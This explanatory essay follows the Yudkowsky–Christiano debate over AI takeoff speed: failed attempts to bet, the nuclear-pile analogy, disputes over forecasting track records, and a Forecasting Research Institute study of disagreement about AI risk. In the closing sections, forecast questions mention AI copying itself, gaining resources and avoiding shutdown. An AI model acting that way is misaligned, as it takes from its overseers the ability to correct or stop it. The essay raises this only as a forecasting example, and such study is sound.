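Yudkowsky said that in some sad scenarios Christiano declaring him right six months before the end would have a tiny benefit. Christiano said he cared a lot about those six months, but thought the truth would probably be clearer by then with or without a bet. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about other people's ability to notice. Christiano did not want to finalize any bet until Yudkowsky had some way to come out ahead.

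A week later, Yudkowsky tried to find an earlier test of the first disagreement. He asked Christiano to name the least impressive thing that could not happen before world output had doubled within a four-year period. If it happened before then, people would have a little time to notice that Christiano had been wrong. In return, Yudkowsky suggested a list of things that he thought AI could not do until the very end. He expected to be wrong about some of these, because the first tasks AI managed would be those whose difficulty he had overestimated, but being wrong about more than half would be a bad sign for his view.

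Christiano and Yudkowsky made similar predictions about the obvious candidates for a bet. Christiano expected to name things like automated factories that build more automated factories within a year, and Yudkowsky admitted that he would find this prediction obvious. They also considered a demanding Turing test, in which capable judges try hard to tell an AI from a person and learn from repeated attempts. Christiano did not expect an AI to pass before the four-year doubling, and Yudkowsky did not expect it before the end of the world, so a pass while the economy was still growing at ordinary rates would surprise them both.

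### Surprises in unknown places

Yudkowsky expected some trends to break upward but could not say which. He said that in 2015 he could not have predicted that Go would be one of them. To bet against Christiano in 2015, he would have needed to place bets on many trends.

He proposed that Christiano sell him insurance against upward breaks. Suppose a policy pays $100 if a given benchmark rises far above its trend. A seller who puts the chance at 5% should accept a little over $5 for the policy, and a buyer who puts it at 20% should be glad to pay anything under $20. With 20 such policies, that buyer would expect about four to pay out, without having to predict which trends will break.

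The two men could not agree on the price. Yudkowsky thought that someone who expected a smooth world should sell the insurance cheaply, but that Christiano would only want to sell at the market price. He compared this insurance to options on the American stock market, contracts that pay out if prices move far enough. Christiano answered that such options cost much more than the real frequency of crashes would justify, because people value money more after a crash. He said he would take this into account when betting dollars, but not when betting for credit alone. He then offered to sell options on sharp rises at better than market odds.

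The stock market was a poor model for the bets they wanted, since an option's price depends both on how likely a crash is and on how useful money would be afterward. Christiano returned to the original idea and said they had a bet if Yudkowsky could suggest any way to measure how much breaks upward. Yudkowsky did not suggest one. He said he might not accept a portfolio bet even if Christiano offered it, but that other people might see the prices and be surprised by how unpredictable Christiano thought the world was.

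Cotra tried to make the portfolio concrete by asking Yudkowsky to bet that scores on MATH, a benchmark of school contest problems, would rise faster than Christiano expected. When he hesitated, she asked whether he would bet on six benchmarks, in case the result on one depended too much on luck. He replied that he would first want to know that Christiano's forecast differed from his own default.

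Cotra next suggested that Yudkowsky bet against a method instead of against Christiano. The method would estimate how large a model companies would pay for, then predict its score by extrapolating the relation between size and score. This would have fixed the forecast in advance, without relying on Christiano's judgment. Christiano thought it safer for Yudkowsky to bet against Christiano's actual view. Cotra then suggested betting only on whether scores would keep following the relation or rise above it, but they did not agree on terms for that either.

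Yudkowsky would probably have won a bet on MATH. In June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. It scored 50% on MATH, up from a best score of about 7% a year earlier.

### Eight events at 4% and 12%

While discussing the olympiad with Yudkowsky in the comments, Christiano worked out what a basket might be worth. He imagined eight events like an AI winning gold, with him giving each a 4% chance and Yudkowsky giving each 12%.

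If the events are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.96⁸, or 72%, on Christiano's numbers and 0.88⁸, or 36%, on Yudkowsky's. Christiano would therefore gain a factor of 2.0, or one bit, if none happens. If exactly one happens, Yudkowsky gains a factor of 3 from that event, because 12% is three times 4%, and loses a factor of 0.96 / 0.88, or 1.09, on each of the other seven. His net gain is 3 / 1.09⁷, or about 1.6, which Christiano rounded to 1.5. If exactly two happen, Yudkowsky gains a factor of about 5.3.

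The basket would have been much more informative than the forecast they made. If Yudkowsky's 12% were exactly right, he could expect to gain 0.64 bits, compared with 0.05 bits from the olympiad forecast on the same assumption. The difference comes partly from having eight questions and partly from wider disagreement on each.

However, events in AI are rarely independent. At the extreme, all eight might depend on the same advance, so that either all or none would happen. Christiano would then gain a factor of only 1.09 if nothing happened, the same as from a single question.

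A milder connection also matters. Suppose AI research is equally likely to go through a boom or a slump, and neither man knows which is coming. In the table, the chances still average 4% and 12%, but they differ between a boom and a slump.

| Effect of a boom or slump | Christiano's gain if none happens | Yudkowsky's gain if exactly one happens |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| A boom raises each chance by half, and a slump halves it | 1.8 | 1.5 |
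| The events can happen only in a boom, which doubles each chance | 1.4 | 0.8 |

If no events happen, the reason may be a slump, so Christiano gets less credit. A single event makes a boom more likely, and in a boom Yudkowsky should have expected more than one. In the last row he should have expected about two, so a single event counts slightly against him.

Progress in different fields can be linked. Reasoning models, for example, improved at mathematics, programming and science within a few months of each other, so three bets on those fields would have provided much less evidence than three independent bets. A good set of bets would have needed to cover fields with little in common.

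### Spoiled estimates and a three-year review

Even when both had an opinion, hearing one person's estimate could bias the other's. On 21 September, Christiano said he would be a bit surprised if halving the workers needed for a product lowered its cost by only half as much as the savings calculated on paper suggested. Yudkowsky wished Christiano had asked him for an estimate first, because his own sense of such quantities was vague and he could not ignore Christiano's figure.

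They began to hide their numbers with Discord's spoiler feature, but then had to work out who could read what, and when. Yudkowsky asked Cotra to read everything and tell him when it was safe to look. The method had already failed once, when Christiano read Yudkowsky's guess of $10 trillion for AI spending before giving the same figure.

Christiano suggested that each man write down quick guesses, then record revised forecasts after hearing the other's arguments, perhaps with Shulman checking the facts. Comparing the two sets with events would test their intuitions and their considered judgment, respectively.

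Yudkowsky had proposed something looser a few minutes earlier. He and Christiano would discuss where they thought AI was going over the next three years, and somebody would review what they had said when the three years were up. A prediction that one of them made and the other marked with a thumbs-up would favor neither if it came true. Christiano soon ruled out an AI that passes a demanding Turing test without being economically valuable, and guessed that Yudkowsky did not expect one either. Yudkowsky responded with a thumbs-up.

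Cotra wanted Yudkowsky and Christiano to write their expectations in a spreadsheet, because chat logs are annoying to read and score. Yudkowsky thought a spreadsheet would take so much work that it would never happen, and that someone could pay people to make one from the chat later. Christiano thought the exercise would have much of the value of real bets. He accepted that they might both later think they had been right, but said that this would be revealing too.

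The review was due in September 2024, but nobody seems to have carried it out. After the 2025 olympiad, one reader reread part of the first evening's log and thought Christiano looked slightly better, because he had predicted more revenue and investment before AGI and smoother improvement in coding. The reader also noted that Christiano had been wrong about Nvidia and that Yudkowsky had predicted the olympiad well, and hoped others would use language models to help grade the predictions properly.

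A proper review would still have to guess how surprised each man would have been by the result, because they gave no probabilities for most of what they said that afternoon. In the February 2022 discussion hosted by MIRI, Christiano said his picture of the future gave probabilistic answers to many more questions than Yudkowsky's seemed to. He contrasted this with "bailing" on the grounds that the future is hard to predict.

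### Bets paid in advance

Yudkowsky had already made a bet about the end of the world with Bryan Caplan, an economist known for winning his public bets. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, so that Yudkowsky would have the use of the money even if he was right. Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI with goals of its own ends the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017).

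Caplan sets out simple rules for settling the bet in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. The world has not ended if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

The bet is weak evidence of how likely Yudkowsky thought it was that the world would end. Doubling money in 13 years means earning about 5.5% a year after inflation, and Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed the $100 from a bank at a lower rate, that would have been better for him whatever he believed about AI, because the end of the world would cancel either debt. He also had another motive. He asked Caplan to mention in the announcement that he was trying to exploit Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets to save the world.

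Cotra nevertheless cited the bet in September 2021 as a sign that Yudkowsky had strong views about timing, and soon afterward said he put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at more than two-thirds. Bensinger later added a note to the log saying that Yudkowsky had made no such prediction.

The price of such a bet has since risen. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world survives until the same date. That would double Caplan's money in less than four years, a return of at least 19% a year. Ignoring interest, someone should take the money in either bet only if they think the chance of the world ending by then is above 50%. Spread evenly over each bet's term, a 50% chance is about 5% a year for Yudkowsky's bet and at least 16% a year for Colbourn's.

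Caplan added that people who took such pessimism seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he had never met anyone who claimed to be doing this. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who thinks the world has a 50% chance of ending by 2030 also sees a 50% chance of having to repay the loan.

Paying in advance lets Yudkowsky collect money from the bet, but it doesn't let him earn credit for being right. He received his $100 for agreeing to the terms, and would have received it even if his view of AI were completely wrong. If he wins, nobody will be left to change their mind, and until 2030 the bet can only count against him. If he had thought the risk was a steady 5% a year and Caplan had thought it was almost zero, each year that the world survived would add about 0.07 bits of evidence for Caplan's view, or roughly 0.7 bits after ten years. Yudkowsky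 would reject the assumption of a steady risk, but no other assumption would let him gain from a year in which the world survives.

Someone who expects AI to have large effects that people survive can make a more ordinary bet. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet that Karnofsky wins, for $5,000, if at least one of several conditions plausibly holds in any year through 2044. One condition requires inflation-adjusted world output to reach at least four times an earlier level. Caplan, who expects AI to take decades to transform the economy, will judge whether that has happened. Karnofsky could collect after an economic boom and get credit from readers, but Yudkowsky did not expect such a boom to come first.

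## Whether a discontinuity view may decline to forecast the path

Bets were hard to arrange partly because Yudkowsky claimed to know little about the near future. "I don't think I know a lot about the before-end-of-days," he told Christiano on 21 September 2021, in the log by Christiano and colleagues. He was far more confident about the end itself. Christiano and Cotra doubted that anyone could know so much about the end without knowing more about the years before it.

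### Knowing the end without knowing the path

People can have good reason to expect a development without being able to forecast the path to it. A commenter on the debate pointed out that early in the 20th century, someone could have compared the masses of uranium and lighter atoms and worked out that splitting uranium would release an enormous amount of energy. Studying the slow improvement of ordinary explosives would not have shown this. But nobody could have used the masses to work out when a bomb would exist or what earlier attempts would look like.

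Yudkowsky's claim about AI has the same form. The path depends on regulators, companies' choices and which research idea happens to work, and he thought he knew little about any of these. He expected events to become more predictable in the last phase, when an AGI would start its own economy instead of joining the human one.

He also had a reason to expect surprises he could not name beforehand. Researchers try many ideas, and the one that succeeds may be a "weird trick" he would have rated poorly. Suppose 100 groups each try an idea with a 1% chance of breaking through some limit. He would be right to doubt each idea, yet the chance that at least one works is 63%.

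A large event also does not need a smaller one before it. Commenting on Christiano's essay in their log, Yudkowsky argued that the attacks of 11 September 2001 did not have to follow an attack in which someone flew a small plane into a building and killed 100 people. He added that even if such an attack had happened, the world would have reacted to the two events completely differently.

Another commenter argued that the reason to expect a jump when AI can do research on its own is that it could then improve itself. That reason has no bearing on whether earlier systems improve in jumps, so ten years of smooth progress would be no evidence against a jump at that point. This is the best argument for declining to forecast the path, but by the same reasoning, sudden progress along the way, such as AlphaGo's, is not evidence for the discontinuity view.

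### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky's main illustration of a threshold was a nuclear pile, a stack of uranium and graphite in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. One starting neutron leads on average to k neutrons, then k², then k³, and if k is below 1, the total is 1 + k + k² + ... = 1 / (1 − k).

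| k | Total neutrons from one starting neutron | 1 divided by the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Above 1 | Grows without limit | – |

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book on AI, repeats the comparison. It stresses that nothing about the individual atoms changes at the threshold; workers have only added a little more uranium.

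How much warning people get depends on how fast k moves. Suppose k starts at 0.9 and rises by 0.01 a week. The total goes from 10 to 20 in five weeks, to 50 in another three and to 100 a week later. The pile reaches the threshold the week after that. If the workers instead raise k from 0.95 to 1.05 in one step, the last total they measure before the runaway is 20.

Whether people can forecast the path also depends on what they measure. In the slow case, a plot of the total gets steeper and steeper, and people may not know where it leads. If they plot 1 divided by the total, they see a straight line falling from 0.10 to 0.09 to 0.08, and can predict after two weeks that it will reach zero in the tenth. Enrico Fermi's team used a similar method when they built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942. They measured neutrons as they built it, and knew in advance roughly which layer would make it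 critical. But someone who judged nuclear technology by its power output would have seen almost nothing, since even the finished reactor produced only about half a watt at first.

Revenue and economic growth may be as uninformative about AI as power output was about Fermi's pile. The closest equivalent to k, the pile's neutron multiplication factor, would be how much further improvement each improvement to an AI makes possible without human help, and nobody has measured that. Yudkowsky granted in the comments that smooth trends could in principle predict sudden new abilities, but only if people had first watched AI develop on a few other planets and learned where on the trend each ability appears. Fermi had a similar basis for prediction, because his team had a theory of chain reactions and had built many smaller test piles.

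Crossing the threshold does not determine how fast the reaction grows either. If k is 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles about every 693 generations. If a generation lasts a tenth of a second, doubling takes more than a minute, so operators have time to insert control rods. If it lasts a thousandth of a second, doubling takes about 0.7 seconds. An AI that can keep improving itself might likewise need two years or two hours, depending on how long each round of improvement takes.

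One commenter objected that the analogy mixes two variables. In a pile, the amount of uranium determines k, but the number of neutrons grows explosively, and adding neutrons does not change k. The simplest models of an AI improving itself have only one variable, the AI's intelligence, and no separate factor to push past 1.

The objection matters because a model with one variable can behave as Christiano expected. Suppose an AI with twice the ability improves itself at twice the percentage rate. If its first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three. Christiano predicted this sequence for the period after AI takes over its own development. Growth becomes extremely fast, but the fast growth doesn't start at any single moment, and anyone measuring the AI's ability sees it accelerate.

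There is again a threshold if an AI's capability affects how much further improvement each improvement leads to. Below some level, an improvement might lead to further improvements only 0.9 times as large, so progress would stop without human help. Above that level, the ratio might be 1.1, and progress could continue on its own. Human researchers would then correspond to the workers who add uranium. The analogy therefore shows that AI could have a hidden threshold, but whether it does depends on how this ratio changes with capability.

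Even if AI progress has a real threshold, that would not explain why AI should be so powerful after crossing it. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* points out that older explosives also relied on chain reactions. Nuclear weapons were so much stronger because they drew on a different source of energy. Someone who expects a similar leap from AI needs a separate argument about how much a self-improving system could achieve.

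Yudkowsky's evidence for a threshold comes largely from human evolution. In an older passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he wrote that the difference between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" one, as if general intelligence were a machine that becomes far more powerful when someone adds the last gear. "Lightly" is a fair description, because a single case is a weak basis for great confidence about where AI progress ends up.

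### Three positions and their scores

Someone who expects a discontinuity can forecast the years before it as a gradualist would, spread their probability more widely, or give no probabilities at all. Yudkowsky did each of these at different times. He agreed with Christiano about the next three years of computer chips, expected more benchmarks to jump than Christiano did, and usually declined to name a year for AGI.

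To compare the three, suppose a gradualist gives a 10% chance that a trend will break upward this year. The table shows how many bits each of the others gains or loses relative to the gradualist.

| Position | The trend holds | The trend breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Same forecast, 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Wider forecast, 30% | −0.36 | +1.58 |
| No probability | No score | No score |

Someone who expects a discontinuity but forecasts the same trend as the gradualist can neither lose nor gain credit against the gradualist before the predicted jump. If the trend holds, both will have forecast better than people who expected progress to stall, but the result gives no reason to prefer either view of takeoff.

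Spreading probability widely is still a forecast. If a wide forecaster gives each trend a 30% chance of breaking and a gradualist gives it 10%, the wide forecaster loses a little ground each time a trend holds, and after 20 hold in a row the gradualist is ahead by about 150 to 1. If four of the 20 break, the wide forecaster comes out slightly ahead, but if only three do, the gradualist does. A wide forecaster who expects to come out ahead must therefore think that trends break at least about a fifth of the time, which anyone can check.

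Wide forecasts are also less neutral than they sound, because they depend on a choice of scale that uncertainty alone does not settle. During the September conversation, Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky simply had a very broad distribution over the length of takeoff, so that "less than a month" got a lot of probability because many possible lengths are under a month. Yudkowsky answered, "not exactly?" Someone might think takeoff could last anywhere from two hours to 20 years. If they spread their probability evenly over calendar time, a takeoff shorter than a month has a 0.4% chance. If they spread it evenly over doublings, so that two to four hours is as likely as five to ten years, the chance is 52%.

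Uncertainty does count against very specific claims, and Christiano offered this as a possible reading of Yudkowsky's argument. Both men expected overwhelming AI eventually, but Christiano also predicted that output would first double within four years. In a messy world, such additional predictions often turn out wrong. That is a reason to give his prediction a lower probability, but it does not make a sudden takeoff the most likely alternative.

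Someone who gives no probability can't get a bad score, but they also have no score to cite. Their arguments may still be excellent, and other people can judge them on their merits.

### Confidence about the end

Cotra thought Yudkowsky's confidence in early AGI made his forecast narrower than Christiano's, although he presented it as more uncertain. She also thought someone who expected a decisive insight should be able to say what AI could not do before that insight arrived. She asked why it should become so much easier to disagree with the superforecasters in the final phase.

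Disagreement about where AI ends up implies disagreement about an earlier event only if that event is more likely under one outcome than the other. Suppose Anna gives a 60% chance that AI will become overwhelming by some date, while Ben gives 20%. Both think a certain warning sign is 80% likely to appear beforehand if AI will become overwhelming by then, and 30% likely if it won't. Anna should then give the sign a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 60%, while Ben should give it 40%, so they could bet on whether it appears. But if both think the sign is 30% likely either way, they will give it the same probability however much they disagree about the outcome.

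Yudkowsky could therefore consistently decline to forecast the path if he thought that almost nothing visible becomes more likely when the end is near. He did not quite hold that strong view. He expected AI to pass through the human range on narrow tasks faster and faster, and he offered to list achievements he thought would not come until the very end. These beliefs are forecasts about the path, even if he could not attach exact numbers to them.

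Christiano also found it strange that Yudkowsky believed in a deep truth about AGI that people who extend trends would miss, but did not seem to know of similar truths about anything else. He asked whether there were other examples of predictable deep changes hidden beneath surface trends. If Yudkowsky's way of thinking was generally better, it should also have worked on ordinary questions, but if it worked only for AGI, ordinary events could not show that it worked.

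Christiano's main complaint was that Yudkowsky was being inconsistent. Yudkowsky kept saying that events had surprised people who thought like Christiano, but Christiano argued that if their methods agreed on every question before the end, their track records could not differ. He was happy either to discuss the arguments without appealing to past success or to make bets.

This objection is correct whoever is right about takeoff. Someone may decline to forecast the path, but they can't then fairly say that the events they declined to forecast keep proving them right.

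In the comments, Christiano also tried to turn Yudkowsky's uncertainty into forecasts. Yudkowsky had suggested that after any jump, people can find some measure that was smooth all along, though nobody knows beforehand which one. Christiano said that, if so, he should give a higher probability than Yudkowsky to each particular measure staying smooth, and that he could start naming measures.

### Yudkowsky's replies

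Yudkowsky thought Christiano was underestimating how strange the future looks before it happens. He argued that someone thinking the same way five million years ago would have dismissed the idea that brains could overtake evolution. Even 20,000 years ago, that person would have noted that the hominids' handaxes did not begin to compare with livers and wasp stings. Christiano disagreed, because culture was by then already changing human life much faster than evolution ever had. He thought an observer could have seen that something enormous was coming within tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano would have picked a different and less informative trend at the time.

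Yudkowsky and Christiano then tried to settle the matter by looking at a real forecaster, the roboticist Hans Moravec. Yudkowsky remembered Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* as right about computing power but wrong about AI, because he thought it had predicted human-level machines by about 2010. When they looked up the passage, they found that Moravec had estimated a humanlike computer would need ten trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Christiano read the book as predicting human-level AI around 2030, which would make Moravec one of the most accurate forecasters of the time even by Yudkowsky's standards.

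Yudkowsky considered this a perfect example of the problem, because people had decided afterwards which line on the graph counted as the prediction, and this made the future look less surprising than it had been. Christiano admitted that there was no strong reason to wait for cheap personal computers. But MIRI's summary of a later reply by Karnofsky lists the claim that Moravec's predictions look good in hindsight. Careful readers of the text still could not agree on what it had forecast thirty-three years after the book came out.

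This supports Yudkowsky's distrust of hindsight, but it applies equally to his own claims that he was less surprised than others. Writing down probabilities in advance would have protected both sides from hindsight bias.

Yudkowsky answered that gradualists should be the ones to provide forecasts, which is why he suggested that Christiano publish his without an opponent. He did not think it was enough to say afterwards that GPT-3 had been unsurprising. He thought Amodei deserved some credit for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because Amodei had clearly predicted such progress beforehand.

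This is partly fair, because a gradualist who publishes a confident forecast can compare it with the public's or the superforecasters' without Yudkowsky taking part. But Christiano's predictions felt boring to him, and he saw little point in announcing that nothing crazy would happen. He asked what he was supposed to do in a contest between someone who thinks crazy things happen all the time and someone who thinks they are rare. A list of correct but boring predictions would not settle that contest unless Yudkowsky also gave probabilities.

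### Whether a deep theory should make new predictions

Ngo had pressed Yudkowsky on a similar point earlier on 14 September. According to MIRI's summary, he doubted that Yudkowsky's idea of "consequentialism", roughly choosing actions for their consequences, was very useful for predicting what powerful AI would do. Yudkowsky connected the idea with expected utility theory, in which an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the action with the highest total.

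Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. He thought a deep theory should help explain things in unexpected areas, as evolution has. He also warned that people easily overestimate how strongly existing data support an elegant theory, and that almost the only reliable protection against this was to make predictions that could fail.

Yudkowsky replied that a deep theory's predictions often seem too obvious to count. Evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex, but anyone who hears this says they already knew it. Expected utility theory predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. He added that there were only two major examples of general problem-solving to learn from, natural selection and humans, and everyone had already seen the results of both. He would have loved a theory with a long list of confirmed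 new predictions. Since he didn't have one, he compared himself to someone lost in a forest trying to work out which way is north, who should be less confident than someone with a map.

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether a theory must predict a fact before its discovery to gain support from it. Karl Popper held that a theory earns support by making risky predictions that could easily have failed. Imre Lakatos judged whole research programs by whether they kept predicting new facts or were only adjusted to fit facts that others had found. John Worrall and others later argued that the date of a fact's discovery matters less than whether the theorist used the fact to build the theory. In 1915 Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than 50 years. This was strong evidence because the theory contained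 nothing that Einstein could adjust to get the right answer.

A likelihood ratio also doesn't depend on when it is calculated. If a theory gave an event a probability of 80% and its rival gave it 20%, the ratio is four to one both before and after the event. But people who already know the result may choose their probabilities to fit it. The philosopher Patrick Maher compared someone who correctly predicts a long series of coin tosses with someone who is shown the results and then recites them. Both give the same list, but only the predictor has given us a reason to trust their guess about the next toss, since the chance of predicting even ten tosses correctly by luck is one in 1,024.

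On this account, human evolution can support the idea of a core of generality, but Yudkowsky cannot also use it as an independent test, because he drew the idea largely from that example. Gradualists likewise cannot use a trend as an independent test if they chose it after seeing where it went.

In the comments, Yudkowsky argued that Ngo was conflating two kinds of idea. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and astronomers used it to find Neptune. Probability theory is a tool more like arithmetic, which nobody tests through such discoveries. It is more useful to ask how we know that the tool fits a particular case. This is a good distinction, but it doesn't answer most of Ngo's challenge, because the statement that future AI systems will closely resemble ideal consequentialists is a claim about the world and needs its own evidence.

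Ngo replied that he could not tell from the outside whether Yudkowsky had a precise theory or an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky might be right to trust his own intuitions, but other people did not share them and had heard equally confident claims about AGI and capitalism, or AGI and symbolic logic. A few impressive predictions would have helped them tell the difference.

John Wentworth tried to supply a test from biology. Bacteria can often turn chemical A into B and also B into A, and doing both at once would waste energy. Expected utility theory suggests, more generally, that it should be possible to assign every chemical in the cell a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction that uses up more value than it produces. Wentworth had not seen any data on whether this was true. Adam Shimi worried that the claim would be hard to disprove, because Wentworth had said that an exception would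 probably turn out to have some undiscovered use. Wentworth answered that if biologists looked and found no such use, that would count heavily against the theory.

Ngo welcomed the example and wanted more like it. It shows that a very abstract theory can make a prediction that might fail. But if the prediction came true, that would mainly support the theory as a description of cells, and drawing a conclusion about the speed of takeoff would still require an argument.

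### The dispute over track records

The argument became more heated when Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says nobody can know when it will come, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argues that to earn a reputation as a forecaster, a person must record forecasts in advance, make them clear enough to judge, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck.

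The question arose from two remarks about Metaculus. In April 2022, its forecasters moved their median date for a weak form of AGI about five years earlier, and in May they moved it earlier again by about the same amount. Yudkowsky wrote that he had spent his life watching others slowly make updates that he had made six years before. He wondered whether Metaculus forecasters should predict what their own forecast would be in three years.

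He was appealing to a sound principle. Someone who already knows that they will raise their probability to 60% next year should raise it today, so a good forecaster's changes of mind should be impossible to predict. A forecast that keeps moving in one direction may show that people are reacting too slowly.

In the replies, Yudkowsky claimed the second change as a successful prediction, because his question in April had implied that the date would move again. Eli Tyre answered that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. A commenter called artifex added that most Metaculus users would also have expected a five-year drop at some point in three years, because the number moved so much. To show how easy such predictions are, artifex forecast both a five-year drop and a five-year rise on a separate Metaculus question about general AI. Both happened, with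 the median at June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 in September and March 2038 some time later.

Yudkowsky said he avoided stating his own dates because he feared that his spoken probabilities would be "stupider" than his intuitions. He would say only that his behavior seemed to imply a median well before 2050. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* answers that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that without practice he could not know whether his intuitions were any good. It also argues that short-term questions reveal something about long-term judgment. People who do well on three-year questions about AI may still fail on 30-year ones, but they are more likely to do well on them than people who have never tested themselves.

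Several readers thought the post was unfair. Kokotajlo pointed out that Yudkowsky had never literally claimed a great forecasting record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo thought his own AGI forecasts were better than the typical Metaculus user's, but agreed that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it. Bensinger said Yudkowsky was claiming only that Metaculus was wrong about one very hard question. Christiano disagreed with Bensinger. In his experience, Yudkowsky had often said that he predicted better than other people and had used this to dismiss their arguments.

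Yudkowsky had also said that events since his 2008 debate with Hanson had favored his views over Hanson's. Readers' attempts to check this show how hard it is to judge a debate without numbers. Zack Davis recalled that Hanson had expected AI to use Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could learn from ordinary human writing. Language models proved this wrong. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had done better overall, especially on whether general methods would beat specialized ones. But Yudkowsky had also imagined a small team suddenly taking over the world, while real AI projects were growing into billion-dollar operations.

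Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed even that point. He replied that perhaps 30 people had worked at OpenAI when it released GPT-2, and he expected teams of about ten to keep leading the field. Ten months later, Davis counted about 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, which he could do because his forecast had been specific enough to test.

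Elizabeth van Nostrand, whose comments Bensinger posted, defended a middle position. She argued that precise forecasts are much harder to fake than vague ones, but that many important questions do not allow them. Someone may correctly believe that a stock is overpriced and still be unable to profit, because they do not know when the price will fall. The example supports Yudkowsky, who could likewise be right about a discontinuity without being able to forecast the path to it. It also limits what he can claim, since an investor who says only that a stock is overpriced deserves no credit when it drops for a week.

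A month later, Ben Garfinkel criticized Yudkowsky's past predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. After reading old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, he thought the record was worse than he had realized. He later acknowledged that the post had left out how he found his examples, which mattered for judging how representative they were. One reader complained that some people who had refused to count Yudkowsky's informal successes were happy to count his informal failures.

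Jotto999 credited Yudkowsky for his bet with Caplan and his olympiad forecast against Christiano. Yudkowsky had recorded the olympiad forecast in advance, with a probability and fairly clear terms, and the outcome favored his side. But one question is not enough to rule out luck.

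## Later organised attempts to find early disagreements

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for testable disagreements in a chat channel, with no fixed procedure and nobody in charge. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more disciplined search. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this eight-week project, which had 22 paid participants, half of them worried about AI and half skeptical.

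The main question concerned the danger of AI rather than the speed of its progress. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, while the worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and others who knew the field. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with an opponent in which both had to summarize the other's view.

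The estimates changed little, with the skeptics' median rising from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's falling from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously. The groups do not seem to have disagreed because of misunderstanding, since each could state the other's best arguments accurately.

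Scholars who collaborate with their opponents often report mixed results too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What an answer is worth

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for questions whose answers would be known by 2030. The organizers turned the most promising into forecasts, most of which took ten minutes each. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

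Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how much each person could expect to learn from the answer. In one of their examples, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%. These numbers imply that she would otherwise lower it to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%.

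If an estimate moves from p to q, the expected improvement in the person's score is q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)). Moving from 20% to 28% is worth 0.026 bits, and moving to 15.7% is worth 0.009 bits. Weighted by the probability Alice gives each answer, the average is 0.35 × 0.026 + 0.65 × 0.009, or about 0.015 bits. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.72 bits on average, so the question is worth about 2% as much.

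Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the olympiad and said he would revise his view of takeoff if one did. By the same calculation, the olympiad question was worth about 1.3% of what an oracle could have told him about takeoff. That is low, but few of the institute's questions scored higher.

A second measure estimates how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. Blake, a skeptic, gave a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, and Yael, from the worried group, gave 22.9%. They considered whether METR or a similar group would find, by the end of 2030, that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world.

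- **If evaluators find these abilities**, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, which widens the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 30.
- **If they do not**, Blake would stay near 0.2% and Yael would fall to 19.4%, which narrows the gap to about 19 points.

Their combined forecasts give the finding a 22% chance, so the gap should narrow slightly on average, by 5.35% on the study's logarithmic scale. Most of that reduction comes from the case where the finding does not appear, much as Christiano would have earned his "bayes point" in 2021 if none of Yudkowsky's surprises had occurred.

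### The best questions

The table shows six of the questions. Values are percentages of what an oracle would be worth, and all figures are medians.

| Event by 2030 | Probability: worried / skeptics | Value: worried / skeptics | Expected change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
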